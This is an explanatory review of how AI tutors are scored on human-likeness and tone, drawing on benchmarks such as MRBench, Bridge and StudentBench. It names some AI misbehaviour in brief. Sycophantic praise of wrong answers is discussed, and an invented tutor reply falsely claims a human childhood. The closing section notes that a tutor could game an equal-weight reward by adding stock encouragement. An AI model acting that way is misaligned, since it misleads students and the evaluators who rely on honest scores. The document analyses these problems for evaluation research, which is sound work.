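# Human-likeness and tutor tone as criteria for judging AI tutors

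## What do "human-likeness" and "tutor tone" mean for an AI tutor?

An AI tutor is a program that helps a student learn through dialogue. Today it usually runs on a large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The student types a question or an attempted answer, and the program replies with an explanation, a hint or a question. Human-likeness and tutor tone are two of the criteria researchers use to judge these replies. Roughly, human-likeness is whether a reply sounds natural rather than robotic, and tutor tone is whether it is encouraging, neutral or offensive.

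These programs already teach real students. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) describes two from a university programming course, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differing only in their written instructions. In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) compared an hour of AI tutoring with an hour of human tutoring and an hour of unrelated videos, using 2,383 students and questions in the style of the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. The AI tutors planned the lesson, chatted with the student and wrote the practice problems. Students gained as much from them as from expert human tutors, and about six percentage points more than from the videos.

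An experiment like that takes months and thousands of students, so a developer cannot run one to check whether a change to a tutor's instructions helped. Researchers therefore judge the replies themselves. They used to measure how closely a reply matched a reference answer, but this works badly for teaching because many different replies to the same student can be good, as *TutorCaseBench* (2026) explains. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) adds that a bare "Hello" can inflate such scores. Raters now usually score each reply with a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with labels. Human-likeness and tone appear on such lists beside criteria like whether the tutor gives away the answer.

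### Five things "human-like" can mean

The terms for judging computer-written text are inconsistent, and not only in tutoring. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people judged such text. The papers used 204 names for 71 distinct qualities, and more than half defined none of the qualities they judged. The review's own list separates "humanlikeness" (could a human have produced this text?) from "naturalness" (would a native speaker be likely to use it in this situation?). The tutoring criterion is called human-likeness but roughly means naturalness.

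For an AI tutor the word covers at least five things, and a tutor can have any of them without the rest.

Human-likeness can mean that the text reads naturally. This is what raters score under "human-likeness", and replies written by humans don't always score well. Maurya and colleagues included 60 replies by novice human tutors, many of them short and vague, along the lines of "this is a good try". Raters gave the full human-likeness label to 21 of the 60 replies (35%).

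A stricter standard is that a reader cannot tell the text from a person's. The Turing test applies this standard by having an interrogator chat with a human and a machine at the same time and pick out the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 such games. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions described a young introvert who uses slang and knows internet culture, and 36% of the time without that persona. The model was fluent either way, so natural text was not enough to pass as human. *Who are you?* (2026) notes the same dependence on instructions in earlier work, where the best GPT-4 persona passed in 49.7% of games and real people in 66%. Interrogators mostly judged by style, including typos, and some treated a mistake or a gap in knowledge as a sign of humanity. A maths tutor that made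 occasional arithmetic mistakes might well do better on this test.

Human-like features are design choices that invite people to see a person, such as the use of "I", a name, a face, a voice, or talk of feelings. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 that can occur in text alone, grouped into claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and relationship-building, such as empathy or validation. For most of the 14, more than half of the first appearances came in the second to fifth exchange of a conversation, so a rater who sees a single reply would miss those appearances. A tutor can have such features while being open about what it is. For example, *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues,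 2025) includes a line from Meta's assistant that begins "Haha, I'm just an AI".

Whether the student believes the tutor is human is a separate matter. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, told 27 computer science students that they would chat with one human tutor and one AI tutor. The same researcher typed both tutors' messages, and from the eleventh student on did not know which label the student had seen. Thirteen students remarked on how similar the two tutors were. One called the "human" tutor scripted, and another suspected that it was either an AI or a person trying hard to imitate one. Some students found the researcher's tidy punctuation and enthusiasm machine-like even when the tutor was truthfully labeled human.

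Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine, is also different from believing that the machine is a person. A student can know that a tutor is a program and still feel that it is pleased with them. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI*, point out that human-like design does not guarantee anthropomorphism, and that people can anthropomorphize things without such design, as when they see a happy or sad face in a car's headlights.

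Finally, human-likeness can mean teaching as an expert human would. Much of that skill is scaffolding, which means helping students take the next step themselves instead of giving them the answer. None of this requires a personality. In the StudentBench experiment, students who typed to a chat program and students who saw a human tutor on live video made equivalent gains, though this doesn't prove that the program and the human tutors taught in the same way. Maurya and colleagues don't separate this sense from naturalness. They justify their human-likeness criterion partly by the value of behaving like a human expert tutor, but their raters only had to decide whether the reply sounded natural.

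### Tone, warmth, empathy and praise

As a scoring criterion, tone is how a single reply treats the student. People often confuse it with three related ideas.

Warmth is a trait that people see in the tutor as a whole, usually after a conversation. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) treats it that way. Participants rated a chatbot on ten attributes, with warmth grouped with competence and intelligence, and feelings and empathy as separate items. A brisk tutor can send an encouraging message without seeming warm.

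Empathy is a response to a student's feelings, so the tutor needs some sign of them. Maurya and colleagues considered empathy as a criterion but left it out after raters in their pilot found eight criteria sufficient.

Praise is a favourable judgement of the student or their work, and it can be true or false. The tutor in the study by Vu and colleagues had prepared lines such as "Nice work, you did that without help!", which credits something the student really did. But some students found praise artificial when they thought it came from an AI. A tutor can also encourage students without praising them, for example by inviting them to try again. Praise for a wrong answer becomes sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy.

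Tone also overlaps with human-like features. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) made a chatbot more human-like by giving it a person's photo, a human name in place of "bot#156", and a friendly writing style with small talk. The machine-like version was analytical and distant. Because a friendly tone was part of the human-like version, an experiment that uses only the fully human-like and fully machine-like versions can't show whether people reacted to the friendliness or to the other human-like features.

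### Four replies to one wrong answer

In an example from the material Maurya and colleagues used to train their raters, a tutor is taking a student through an expression with brackets and asks, "What is 5 times 6?" The student answers 50. The four replies below are invented.

- Cheerful: "Nice try! You're doing great, keep going!"
- Flat: "Incorrect. 50 is the product of 5 and 10. Compute 5 × 5. Add 5 to the result."
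- Confiding: "Aw, I used to mix up my times tables at school too, and I felt awful! I'm so proud of you for trying. It's 30."
- Coaching: "You're in the right times table: 50 is 5 × 10. What's 5 × 5, and how could you get from there to 5 × 6?"

A rater would probably label them like this.

| Reply | Sounds natural | Could pass for a person's | Human-like features | Student believes it is a person | Teaches as an expert would | Tone |
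|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | Yes | Yes | None | Text does not settle it | No | Encouraging |
| Flat | No | Doubtful | None | Text does not settle it | Largely | Neutral |
| Confiding | Yes | Yes | "I", a childhood, feelings | Text pushes towards yes | No | Encouraging |
| Coaching | Yes | Yes | None | Text does not settle it | Yes | Encouraging |

A rater who scored only human-likeness and tone would give the cheerful reply full marks and the flat one none, even though the cheerful reply leaves the student with 50 and unaware of the mistake. The flat reply shows where the mistake is and breaks the problem into two sums that the student can probably do. The rater would also give the cheerful reply the same score as the coaching one.

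Some cells are debatable. The cheerful reply's "yes" under natural is doubtful because the reply is close to what the human novices wrote, and raters mostly withheld the full human-likeness label from those. A tired person might have written the flat reply. Belief depends less on the wording than on the identity label, meaning what students are told about whether their tutor is a human or an AI. The confiding reply is the exception, because it claims a childhood. If a program sent it, that claim is false, and a rubric that covers only naturalness and tone has no place to record that.

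The confiding reply is also the only one that gives away the answer, but the two don't have to go together. A tutor could claim feelings and scaffold well in the same message, or give away the answer in a cold tone.

### How researchers turn replies into numbers

Raters can score replies one at a time on a rubric, or they can choose the better of two replies to the same message, which is called a pairwise preference. Raters can also compare other material this way. In StudentBench, 51 expert tutors made 2,028 pairwise comparisons of AI-written lesson plans and their practice problems.

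Whatever the format, two raters will sometimes disagree, and raw agreement flatters them, because they would agree fairly often by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two raters each call 75% of replies neutral and 25% encouraging. They would agree by chance on 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625 of replies. If they agree on 85% of replies, kappa is (0.85 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

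*Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) builds an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, because human raters are expensive and do not scale. How far to trust such a judge depends on what it is judging. Ibrahim and colleagues had models from three companies look for human-like behaviours and counted a behaviour as present when at least two models found it. Those judges agreed with human raters about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Maurya and colleagues tried two smaller judges on their tutoring rubric, and on most criteria the judges' scores, if anything, tended to fall as the human scores rose.

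Learning gain is improvement on a test taken without the tutor's help. Northcutt and colleagues computed it as the score after tutoring minus the score before, in percentage points, and adjusted for where students started. The AI tutors' average gain was 0.58 points below the human tutors', with a 90% confidence interval from −2.18 to 1.03. This interval falls within the margin of 4.09 points either way that the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent. The result combines the maths and verbal sections, and they could not establish equivalence for the verbal section alone.

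### Liking, believing and learning

Judging an AI tutor's human-likeness and tone involves three questions: what people like, what they believe about the tutor, and what they learn. Evidence for one is often offered as evidence for another. Preference and satisfaction ratings show what people like. To find out what people believe, for instance that the tutor is a person, understands them or cares, researchers have to ask them. Only a test taken without the tutor can show what they learned.

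Someone may find a chatbot very human-like and wish it were less so, so the chatbot survey with the ten attributes had a separate item on whether people would rather talk to a more or a less human-like system.

The gap between liking and learning is more important for a tutor. In *Self-Efficacy and Favorability Shape Learning from Tutoring Systems and Paper Practice* (2026), students learned more from a tutoring program than from paper exercises, but how favourably they viewed their form of practice predicted their gains only in combination with how confident they were at the start. Good performance during practice can also be a misleading sign of learning. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, cite an experiment in which students with generative AI did better during practice, but then did 17% worse on an exam without it than peers who had never used it.

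Expert opinion is not a safe substitute for testing how much students learn either. StudentBench ranked its AI tutors partly on experts' preferences and partly on how often the transcripts showed teaching behaviours, such as asking the student to explain. Some models that ranked poorly still produced learning gains similar to those from human tutoring. The researchers suspect that fast replies helped, because students who waited less wrote more and, in the maths section, got more practice problems right.

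## How do tutoring benchmarks score the two criteria?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a fixed way of scoring. For AI tutors, the test case is usually a conversation that stops after the student speaks, and raters judge the tutor's next response. The questions raters answer about human-likeness and tone have changed several times since 2002, and the scores depend in good part on the exact wording.

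### From "who said it?" to "more human-sounding"

AutoTutor, a program from the University of Memphis, taught computer literacy to college students about twenty years before large language models were used for tutoring. It spoke through an animated character and used rules to choose each line from a script, based on a statistical estimate of how good the student's typed answer was. Person and Graesser (2002), in *Human or Computer?*, gave it a "bystander Turing test", in which the judge reads a conversation instead of taking part. They cut off 282 of AutoTutor's conversations at a point where it spoke and had six skilled human tutors write what they would have said there. They avoided live conversations partly because the human tutors' pauses to think could have given them away.

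Sixty-four students then read 36 conversations each, half ending in a line from AutoTutor and half in a line from a human tutor. The students answered one question, "Who said it?", on a scale from 1 (definitely a human) to 6 (definitely a computer). AutoTutor's lines averaged 3.52 and the human tutors' lines 3.62, so the students could not tell them apart. Person and Graesser suggest this may be because the human tutors had just read AutoTutor's earlier lines and copied its clipped style.

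A second group of 24 students also rated whether each line was conversationally appropriate and whether it was effective teaching. Again, who had written the line made no difference, but the kind of line affected the teaching ratings. Students rated assertions (4.04 out of 6) and summaries (4.39) as better teaching than hints (3.52) and prompts (3.53), which leave the work to the student. These ratings partly reflected a preference for less effort, and Person and Graesser note that research on teaching favors hints and prompts.

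In *The AI Teacher Test* (2022), Tack and Piech had two chatbots, Blender and GPT-3, reply at 52 moments in real online English lessons. They showed pairs of replies from the chatbots and the actual teacher to members of the public recruited online. For each pair, raters chose which reply a teacher was more likely to have said, rather than who wrote it. They also chose which reply showed more understanding of the student and which helped the student more. They could answer that they couldn't tell. After dropping seven raters who tended to favour the first or second reply because of its position, Tack and Piech had 4,782 comparisons.

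They turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each reply a strength $\alpha$. The chance that a rater prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ depends on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_i - \alpha_j)}}$$

If two respondents had equal strength, raters would pick each one 50% of the time. On speaking like a teacher, the real teachers' average strength was 0.60 above Blender's, so raters would pick the teacher about 65% of the time. On helping the student, the gap was 0.75, so they would pick the teacher about 68% of the time. GPT-3 was further behind the teachers on both criteria.

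"Speaking like a teacher" combines qualities that later benchmarks score separately. Maurya and colleagues say the test covers tone and human-likeness, and this is the only one of its three questions that plausibly could. A friendly person who can't teach should score badly on it, but real teachers sometimes did too. In one lesson, a student completed a sentence with the word "excitement". Blender answered "Excitement is a good one!" and asked for more words, while the teacher wrote "ok good!" and moved on to a sentence about the coronavirus. Blender's reply scored 1.52 on speaking like a teacher, and the teacher's scored −0.90.

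*The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes a public competition that reused the three questions. Eight teams entered, but the organizers could afford human raters only for the best three entries, which they chose using automatic scores. One part of those scores was a program's estimate of how likely it was that a human, not a machine, had written the reply. This measured human-likeness without considering whether the reply taught anything. Automatic scores are also easy to game. One team entered the same GPT-4 replies twice, the second time with "teacher:" in front of each, and Maurya and colleagues list that prefix among the simple strings that can inflate such scores.

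Tone became a separate question in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Its dataset, Bridge, contains 700 chat excerpts from a company that tutored first- to fifth-graders, roughly six to eleven years old, mostly in schools serving low-income families. In each excerpt a student makes a mistake and a novice tutor responds. Schoolteachers recruited online compared the novice's message with a reply from an experienced teacher or a language model, without knowing the source of either. They chose which was more useful, more caring and more human-sounding, and which they would rather send themselves. Their instructions defined caring replies as ones that "express kindness or concern for the student" and build a supportive relationship. The human-sounding question asked which reply sounds "more human, and less like a machine or artificial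 intelligence entity typed it".

Wang and colleagues asked that question for a practical reason. In their preliminary look at the tutoring sessions, poor learning was associated with students being distracted by whether their tutor was human. This is a correlation, and a child who is already lost may be more likely to start wondering about the tutor, but the evidence does come from observing students.

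Answers ran from −2 (the novice's message is much better) to 2 (the alternative is much better). The experienced teachers' replies averaged 0.78 on sounding human. Wang and colleagues also tested three language models with four ways of instructing each. All twelve set-ups scored above zero, from 0.15 to 0.70, so on average the schoolteachers thought the models' replies sounded more human than the messages the human novices had typed. The models did less consistently on care, where four of the twelve set-ups scored below zero.

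### How MRBench works

Maurya and colleagues set out to replace the many overlapping lists of criteria in use with one. Their benchmark, MRBench, has 192 maths conversations, each ending in a student's mistake or confusion. Sixty come from Bridge and 132 from MathDial, a collection in which a human tutor talks to a language model playing a middle-school student.

For each of 192 conversations, Maurya and colleagues had seven language models write the next reply in the role of an expert tutor, producing 1,344 replies. They added one expert human reply per conversation and, for the 60 Bridge conversations, the novice's original message, bringing the total to 1,596. Experienced teachers wrote the expert replies for Bridge, while for MathDial, Maurya and colleagues counted the tutor's next message as the expert reply.

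Four raters, two women and two men, labelled the replies. All had at least a postgraduate degree in computer science and had completed training and a quiz. Maurya and colleagues did not require teaching experience, arguing that raters only need to follow middle-school maths and judge replies as a potential user, such as a student, would. That argument is reasonable for judging whether a reply gives away the answer, but weaker for judging tone, because a computer scientist may misjudge what encourages a seven-year-old. The schoolteachers in the Bridge study may have misjudged this too, since Wang and colleagues warn that teachers and students can disagree about which replies are caring.

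Two raters independently labelled 40 of the 192 conversations, and their average kappa was 0.71, which is usually read as substantial agreement. Only one person labelled each of the other 152. In an earlier pilot, all four raters labelled the same eight conversations and reached 0.65 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Both figures combine all the criteria, so neither shows how well raters agreed on tone or human-likeness in particular.

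The eight criteria are whether the reply recognises the mistake, locates it, reveals the answer, gives correct and relevant guidance, makes clear to the student what to do next ("actionability"), and is consistent with what the student has said, along with its tone and its human-likeness. Each has three labels, one of which counts as desirable. Maurya and colleagues told raters to treat the criteria as independent, so a very helpful reply gets no extra credit for tone.

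The human-likeness question is "Does the tutor's response sound natural rather than robotic or artificial?" The labels are "yes," "to some extent" and "no," and "yes" is the desirable one. Maurya and colleagues argue that effective tutoring requires students to feel a connection with the tutor, which is more likely when the replies seem human-like. They offer no experiment to support this link. They present the criterion as the same one used in the Bridge study, but their reason for it is different. If the problem is that students get distracted by wondering whether the tutor is human, telling them might solve it, even if the tutor still sounded robotic. That would not be enough if students need to feel a connection with the tutor.

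MRBench's question for tone is "Is the tutor's response encouraging, neutral, or offensive?", and only "encouraging" is desirable. Maurya and colleagues link this criterion to "care" in the Bridge study and say it matters especially for language models because they behave unpredictably. But encouragement is narrower than care. In the Bridge study, GPT-4's score for care rose from 0.50 to 0.70 when Wang and colleagues gave it an expert's decisions about what kind of error the student had made and how to respond. The schoolteachers apparently saw some kindness in a reply that dealt with the child's actual problem, but MRBench could still label such a reply neutral.

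The raters found none of the replies offensive, whether a model or a human wrote them, so every tutor scored 100% when Maurya and colleagues merged "encouraging" and "neutral" into "non-offensive". In practice, the tone criterion had only two labels and recorded whether a reply contained some encouragement.

Maurya and colleagues summarise the labels with the desired-label rate, which they call the Desired Annotation Match Rate (DAMR). For a tutor $t$ and a criterion $c$ it is

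$$\text{DAMR}_{t,c} = 100 \times \frac{\text{replies by } t \text{ with the desirable label on } c}{\text{all replies by } t}$$

For example, raters gave the full human-likeness label to 168 of the 192 expert human replies, so the experts' rate is 87.5%. The formula treats the two undesirable labels the same, so a reply that sounds natural "to some extent" scores the same as one that sounds like a machine, and a neutral reply scores the same as an insulting one.

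### What the human tutors and the models scored

These are the rates for two of the teaching criteria and for human-likeness and tutor tone, with the average length of each tutor's replies.

| Tutor | Guidance (%) | Actionability (%) | Tone (%) | Human-likeness (%) | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice humans (60 replies) | 11.7 | 1.7 | 90.0 | 35.0 | 45 |
| Expert humans | 67.2 | 76.0 | 92.2 or 12.2 | 87.5 | 85 |
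| Claude 3 Sonnet | 59.4 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 96.4 | 147 |
| Mistral | 63.5 | 70.3 | 15.1 | 95.3 | 133 |
| Llama 3.1, small (8B) | 45.3 | 42.7 | 19.8 | 93.8 | 205 |
| Llama 3.1, large (405B) | 77.1 | 74.5 | 16.2 | 90.6 | 229 |
| GPT-4 | 76.0 | 46.4 | 37.5 | 89.6 | 198 |
| Gemini | 37.5 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 68.2 | 139 |
| Phi-3 | 17.7 | 12.0 | 45.3 | 52.1 | 231 |

The experts' tone score has two values because Maurya and colleagues' figures conflict. Their main table gives 92.19%. Their breakdown by source gives the experts 14.43% on the Bridge conversations and 11.17% on MathDial, which combine to 12.19%, one digit different from the main figure. For all seven models, the breakdown matches the main tone score. But 92.19% is 177 of 192 replies, while no whole number of replies gives 12.19%, and the breakdown has at least one other error, two swapped column headings. A recount of the labels would show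 which figure is wrong. The novices' score is 90% in both places.

On human-likeness, five of the seven models scored higher than the expert humans, and all seven scored higher than the novices. The criterion is about natural-sounding text, and Maurya and colleagues attribute the models' high scores to their making few or no mistakes of grammar and fluency. People typing in a chat window make such mistakes. For example, one of the teachers' sample replies in the Bridge study begins "Becuase the 6 is greater than 5".

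The novices lost marks for a different reason. Tutors on that company's platform flagged mistakes with ready-made phrases such as "Good try", which sound mechanical even when a person sends them. Maurya and colleagues describe the replies of Phi-3, the lowest-scoring model, as robotic and template-based, which fits the same explanation. So the raters seem to have been reacting to formulaic text, which the human tutors often used.

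On tone, by contrast, the novices scored higher than the models. They were encouraging in 54 of 60 replies (90%), while the models' rates ranged from 15% to 55%. Part of the novices' high score comes from how the Bridge data was collected. To find moments where a student had made a mistake, Wang and colleagues searched the transcripts for tutor messages containing any of seven expressions: "incorrect", "not quite", "bit off", "good try", "great try", "effort" and "recheck". Three of these praise the student for trying, so a message could enter the dataset because it contained "good try" and then be labeled encouraging for the same two words. The other four are neutral or critical, so the search can't account for the whole 90%. The rest probably comes from the tutors' habit of softening every correction.

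The same habit explains how the novices scored so well on tone and so badly on everything that helps a student continue. One novice reply in 60 made clear what the student should do next. In an example from the Bridge study, a child answers that 15 − 6 is 11, and the novice writes only "That was a good effort."

The models mostly went straight to the maths, and plain explanation counts as neutral. Maurya and colleagues say that AI tutors tend to be neutral in task-oriented conversations, and they take this to agree with the Bridge study, though it agrees only in part. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 no advice on how to teach, its most characteristic phrases included "appreciate" with "effort", and "great effort", so models of that generation could readily produce encouragement. How much they produced depended on their instructions and on the model, as the gap between Sonnet's 55% and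 Mistral's 15% also suggests.

Whether expert humans are more encouraging than the models depends on the disputed figure. If 92% is right, they are far more encouraging. If 12% is right, they are slightly less encouraging than any of the models. A neutral tone would then be normal for competent tutors, and "encouraging" would be an odd choice of desirable label.

All seven models were superseded long ago. The scores still help explain how the rubric behaves, but they are weak evidence about the tutors students use now.

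### Tone and empathy in the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The next large competition on AI tutors used the same two collections of conversations but scored neither tone nor human-likeness. *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment* (2025) describes a contest to build automatic graders for tutors' replies. The four criteria, which *GRADE* (2026) also lists, were recognising the mistake, locating it, giving guidance and actionability. The organisers kept these from MRBench's list of eight and also left out coherence and whether the reply reveals the answer.

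Other benchmarks still score what human-likeness mainly measured, but under other names. *EduDial* (2025), a large collection of multi-turn conversations between teachers and students, includes a fluency criterion, which covers whether the teacher communicates clearly and is easy to understand. A reply can be fluent in this sense and still sound like a machine, which may not matter much to a student trying to follow an explanation.

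Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, give up the idea of one fixed list. Their benchmark covers the teaching of English as a second language, and its tasks include planning activities and assessing students as well as teaching them. Each of its roughly 1,000 tasks has its own set of pass/fail criteria in three layers. One layer holds what expert teachers expect of any answer in that area of skill, another holds what the particular task requires, and a third holds constraints that apply everywhere, such as suitability for the learner's age, level of English and culture. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and 10, and the score is

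$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of all criteria the answer meets}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

If a task has two desirable criteria worth 8 and 5 and an undesirable one worth −6, an answer that meets all three gets (8 + 5 − 6) / 13, or 54%. Negative weights let a benchmark penalize too much of a desirable quality, which MRBench's tone criterion can't do. For example, such a benchmark could take points off for praising a wrong answer, while the same praise would earn the desirable tone label on MRBench.

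*TutorCaseBench* is furthest from using a general standard of warmth, although its subject is students who are upset, withdrawn or refusing to work. Its researchers used language models to turn published case studies of such students into 923 short conversations, each ending with the difficult behaviour. The criteria for each case come from what worked for the teachers in the original study, so a kind reply earns credit only if that sort of kindness was part of what helped. A language model judges the tutor's reply against each criterion, and the reply succeeds if it meets at least one, because the criteria are alternatives.

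The test covered eleven language models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate, 55.8%. It did better when it had to say what the tutor should do next (67.0%) than when it had to plan support over several weeks (43.3%). Stock comforting phrases were common among the weaker models. Half of the immediate replies by Llama 4 Maverick, the lowest scorer overall, contained "take a deep breath". For each of the three leading models, the most frequent four-word phrase appeared in only 6 to 9% of immediate replies.

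The researchers also read 50 cases in which all eleven models had failed and found four recurring patterns, one of which was "Empathy/Praise". In one case, a student refuses to present her work because she believes it is wrong, and calls herself stupid. The response documented in the original study was to check the work with her and confirm that it was accurate. The models told her that mistakes are fine, which left her believing she had made one. In another case, a student refuses a reading assignment and disrupts the class. The documented response was to replace the assignment with something simple, such as a crossword or colouring, but the models tried to calm the student down and return to the reading.

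Raters using MRBench's two questions would probably have labelled many of those replies natural and encouraging. One weakness of the TutorCaseBench criteria is that they record what worked for one student in one study, so a reply that would have helped can fail because no teacher in that study tried it. Another is that language models wrote the criteria, although human reviewers who compared a sample with the original papers gave it an average of 2.69 out of 3 for how well the papers supported it.

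## Do the scores separate good tutors from poor ones?

A rubric helps people choose a tutor only if better tutors get higher scores. The most direct test of this for human-likeness and tone is *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, by Rose Niousha and colleagues. It covers 10,235 code submissions from students in an introductory programming course at the University of California, Berkeley, along with the AI tutor's feedback on each. The course enrols about 1,000 students a semester.

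The course used one tutor in autumn 2024 and another in autumn 2025. The first received the problem, the student's code, the results of automatic tests and the student's earlier attempts. The second also had to pick out likely misconceptions from the instructors' list and aim its feedback at them. Niousha and colleagues had an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, score both tutors on MRBench's eight criteria. Their one change to the rubric was to count a neutral tone as desirable too.

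Both tutors scored 100% on tone, but neutral replies were accepted, so only an insult could have lowered that score. They scored 99.56% and 99.94% on human-likeness. The gap is statistically significant, but it amounts to about 14 robotic-sounding replies out of 3,188 for one tutor and 4 out of 7,047 for the other.

Other criteria did separate the tutors. The first tutor gave away the answer in 6% of its replies and the second in 0.35%. The second also located mistakes more accurately (96% against 90%). It leads by 2.3 points when all eight criteria are averaged and by 3.1 points without tone and human-likeness, so including those two criteria makes the tutors look more alike.

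### What students did with the feedback

For each sentence of feedback, the LLM judge compared the student's code before and after, and labeled whether the sentence had influenced the edit and, if so, whether the student had applied it correctly. Depending on the assignment, students acted on 64 to 74% of the first tutor's sentences and 81 to 86% of the second's. The difference in correct use was less consistent. On the first assignment, students correctly applied 56% of the sentences they used from the second tutor and 26% from the first, but by the fourth assignment the first tutor was slightly ahead. The two tutors ran a year apart, with different students.

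Correct edits alone are a poor goal. Students correctly applied 68% of the feedback they used when the first tutor revealed the answer, and 51% when it didn't. For the second tutor, the figures were 79% and 53%. Niousha and colleagues suspect that students were copying.

Students could also rate each reply, and they rated about 38% of them. Niousha and colleagues used a logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a reply changes the odds that a student calls it helpful. They had to drop tone because it never varied, so it couldn't explain differences in the ratings. Human-likeness had no significant effect.

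Students may still care whether a reply sounds robotic. A natural-sounding reply had an estimated three times the odds of a helpful rating than a robotic one did, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about two-thirds to thirteen times the odds. The whole dataset had only 18 robotic replies, and presumably fewer of them were rated, so the regression could hardly have detected an effect of ordinary size.

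Students' use of the feedback was a steadier predictor of their ratings. They tended to rate feedback as more helpful when they acted on more of it and when they applied it correctly, and these estimates barely changed when the rubric's criteria were added to the model. Guidance was the only criterion associated with higher ratings in both versions of the model. But all of these predicted ratings weakly. On a measure of fit where 0 means no better than guessing the average, the two measures of use reached 0.0047, the rubric's criteria 0.0048, and everything together 0.0064. The rating scale also favours correct application as a predictor, because its top option was "helpful, all fixed", and a student who applies the advice correctly is more likely to have fixed everything.

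### What decides between two replies

Raters' choices between replies can show which criteria matter to them. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, first read MRBench's conversations and guessed how much each criterion matters. They gave weights of 1.0 each to guidance, coherence and locating the mistake, 0.5 each to recognising the mistake and actionability, 0.25 each to human-likeness and not revealing the answer, and 0.05 to tone. A middle label such as "to some extent" or "neutral" gets half the weight.

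One of their examples shows the effect of the weights. A student needs the name for a shape with five sides. The expert human's reply is encouraging but gives away part of the answer, while Claude 3 Sonnet's reply is neutral and asks the student to recall the prefix.

| | Expert human | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | To some extent | Yes |
| Tone | Encouraging | Neutral |
| Other six criteria | All desirable | All desirable |
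| Score with equal weights (out of 8) | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Score with Petukhova and Kochmar's weights (out of 4.55) | 4.30 | 4.525 |

The expert's encouragement exactly makes up for the less useful next step with equal weights, but makes up only a tenth of the difference with the unequal weights.

The weights were only a starting point. Four raters, all with at least a master's degree in computer science or language technology, then compared pairs of replies from ten conversations each. On the pairs that all four judged, their kappa was 0.72. Where the weighted scores of two replies differed by more than half a point, the four always agreed with each other, and they sided with the weighted ranking 88% of the time. Afterwards they discussed what had decided their choices and settled on an order, from most to least important:

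1. The reply is factually correct, doesn't contradict the student and contains no nonsense.
2. It shows, directly or indirectly, that there is a mistake and where.
3. It helps step by step and leaves the student something to do.
4. It deals with the student's main misunderstanding.
5. It doesn't give away the final answer.
6. It is clear and follows from what the student said.

The list includes neither human-likeness nor tone. The last level, which rules out awkward or confusing wording, comes closest to human-likeness. Petukhova and Kochmar give "Nice try" as an example of a reply that fails the second level.

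In another of their examples, a child says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. One reply explains that multiplication comes before addition and invites the child to try again. It scores 4.55, the maximum. The other reply, "Great try! What was your first step?", scores 3.30 because it doesn't locate the mistake. The raters preferred the second reply because it leaves the reasoning to the child. Both replies have the desirable labels for tone and human-likeness, so those two criteria don't help to choose between them.

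Raters can only choose between replies by their differences, so when most replies sound natural, naturalness will rarely decide the choice. Its absence from the list may therefore reflect the replies more than the raters' values. Tone did vary in MRBench, so its absence is better evidence that it mattered little to the raters. However, they were neither teachers nor children, and Petukhova and Kochmar caution that other groups might order the list differently.

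### What equal weights would reward in training

The weighting matters most when developers use the scores to train a tutor. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *MathTutorBench*, built a reward model, a program that learns from pairs of replies to give the better reply a higher score. Developers can use such a model to compare tutors, or to adjust a tutor towards the replies that score well. For the pairs from MRBench, the better reply was simply the one with more desirable labels:

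$$f(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbb{1}(\text{reply } y \text{ has the desirable label on criterion } i)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The expert's and Sonnet's replies about the five-sided shape both score 7, so this pair would be left out of the training data, which contains only pairs with a winner.

Suppose one reply is encouraging and natural but offers no guidance, another gives good guidance in a neutral, robotic style, and they are otherwise equally good. The equal count scores the first higher, by 7 to 6, but Petukhova and Kochmar's weights score the second higher, by 4.275 to 3.55. Under the equal count, a tutor in training could also gain a point by opening every reply with "Great effort!", which is much easier than diagnosing a mistake.

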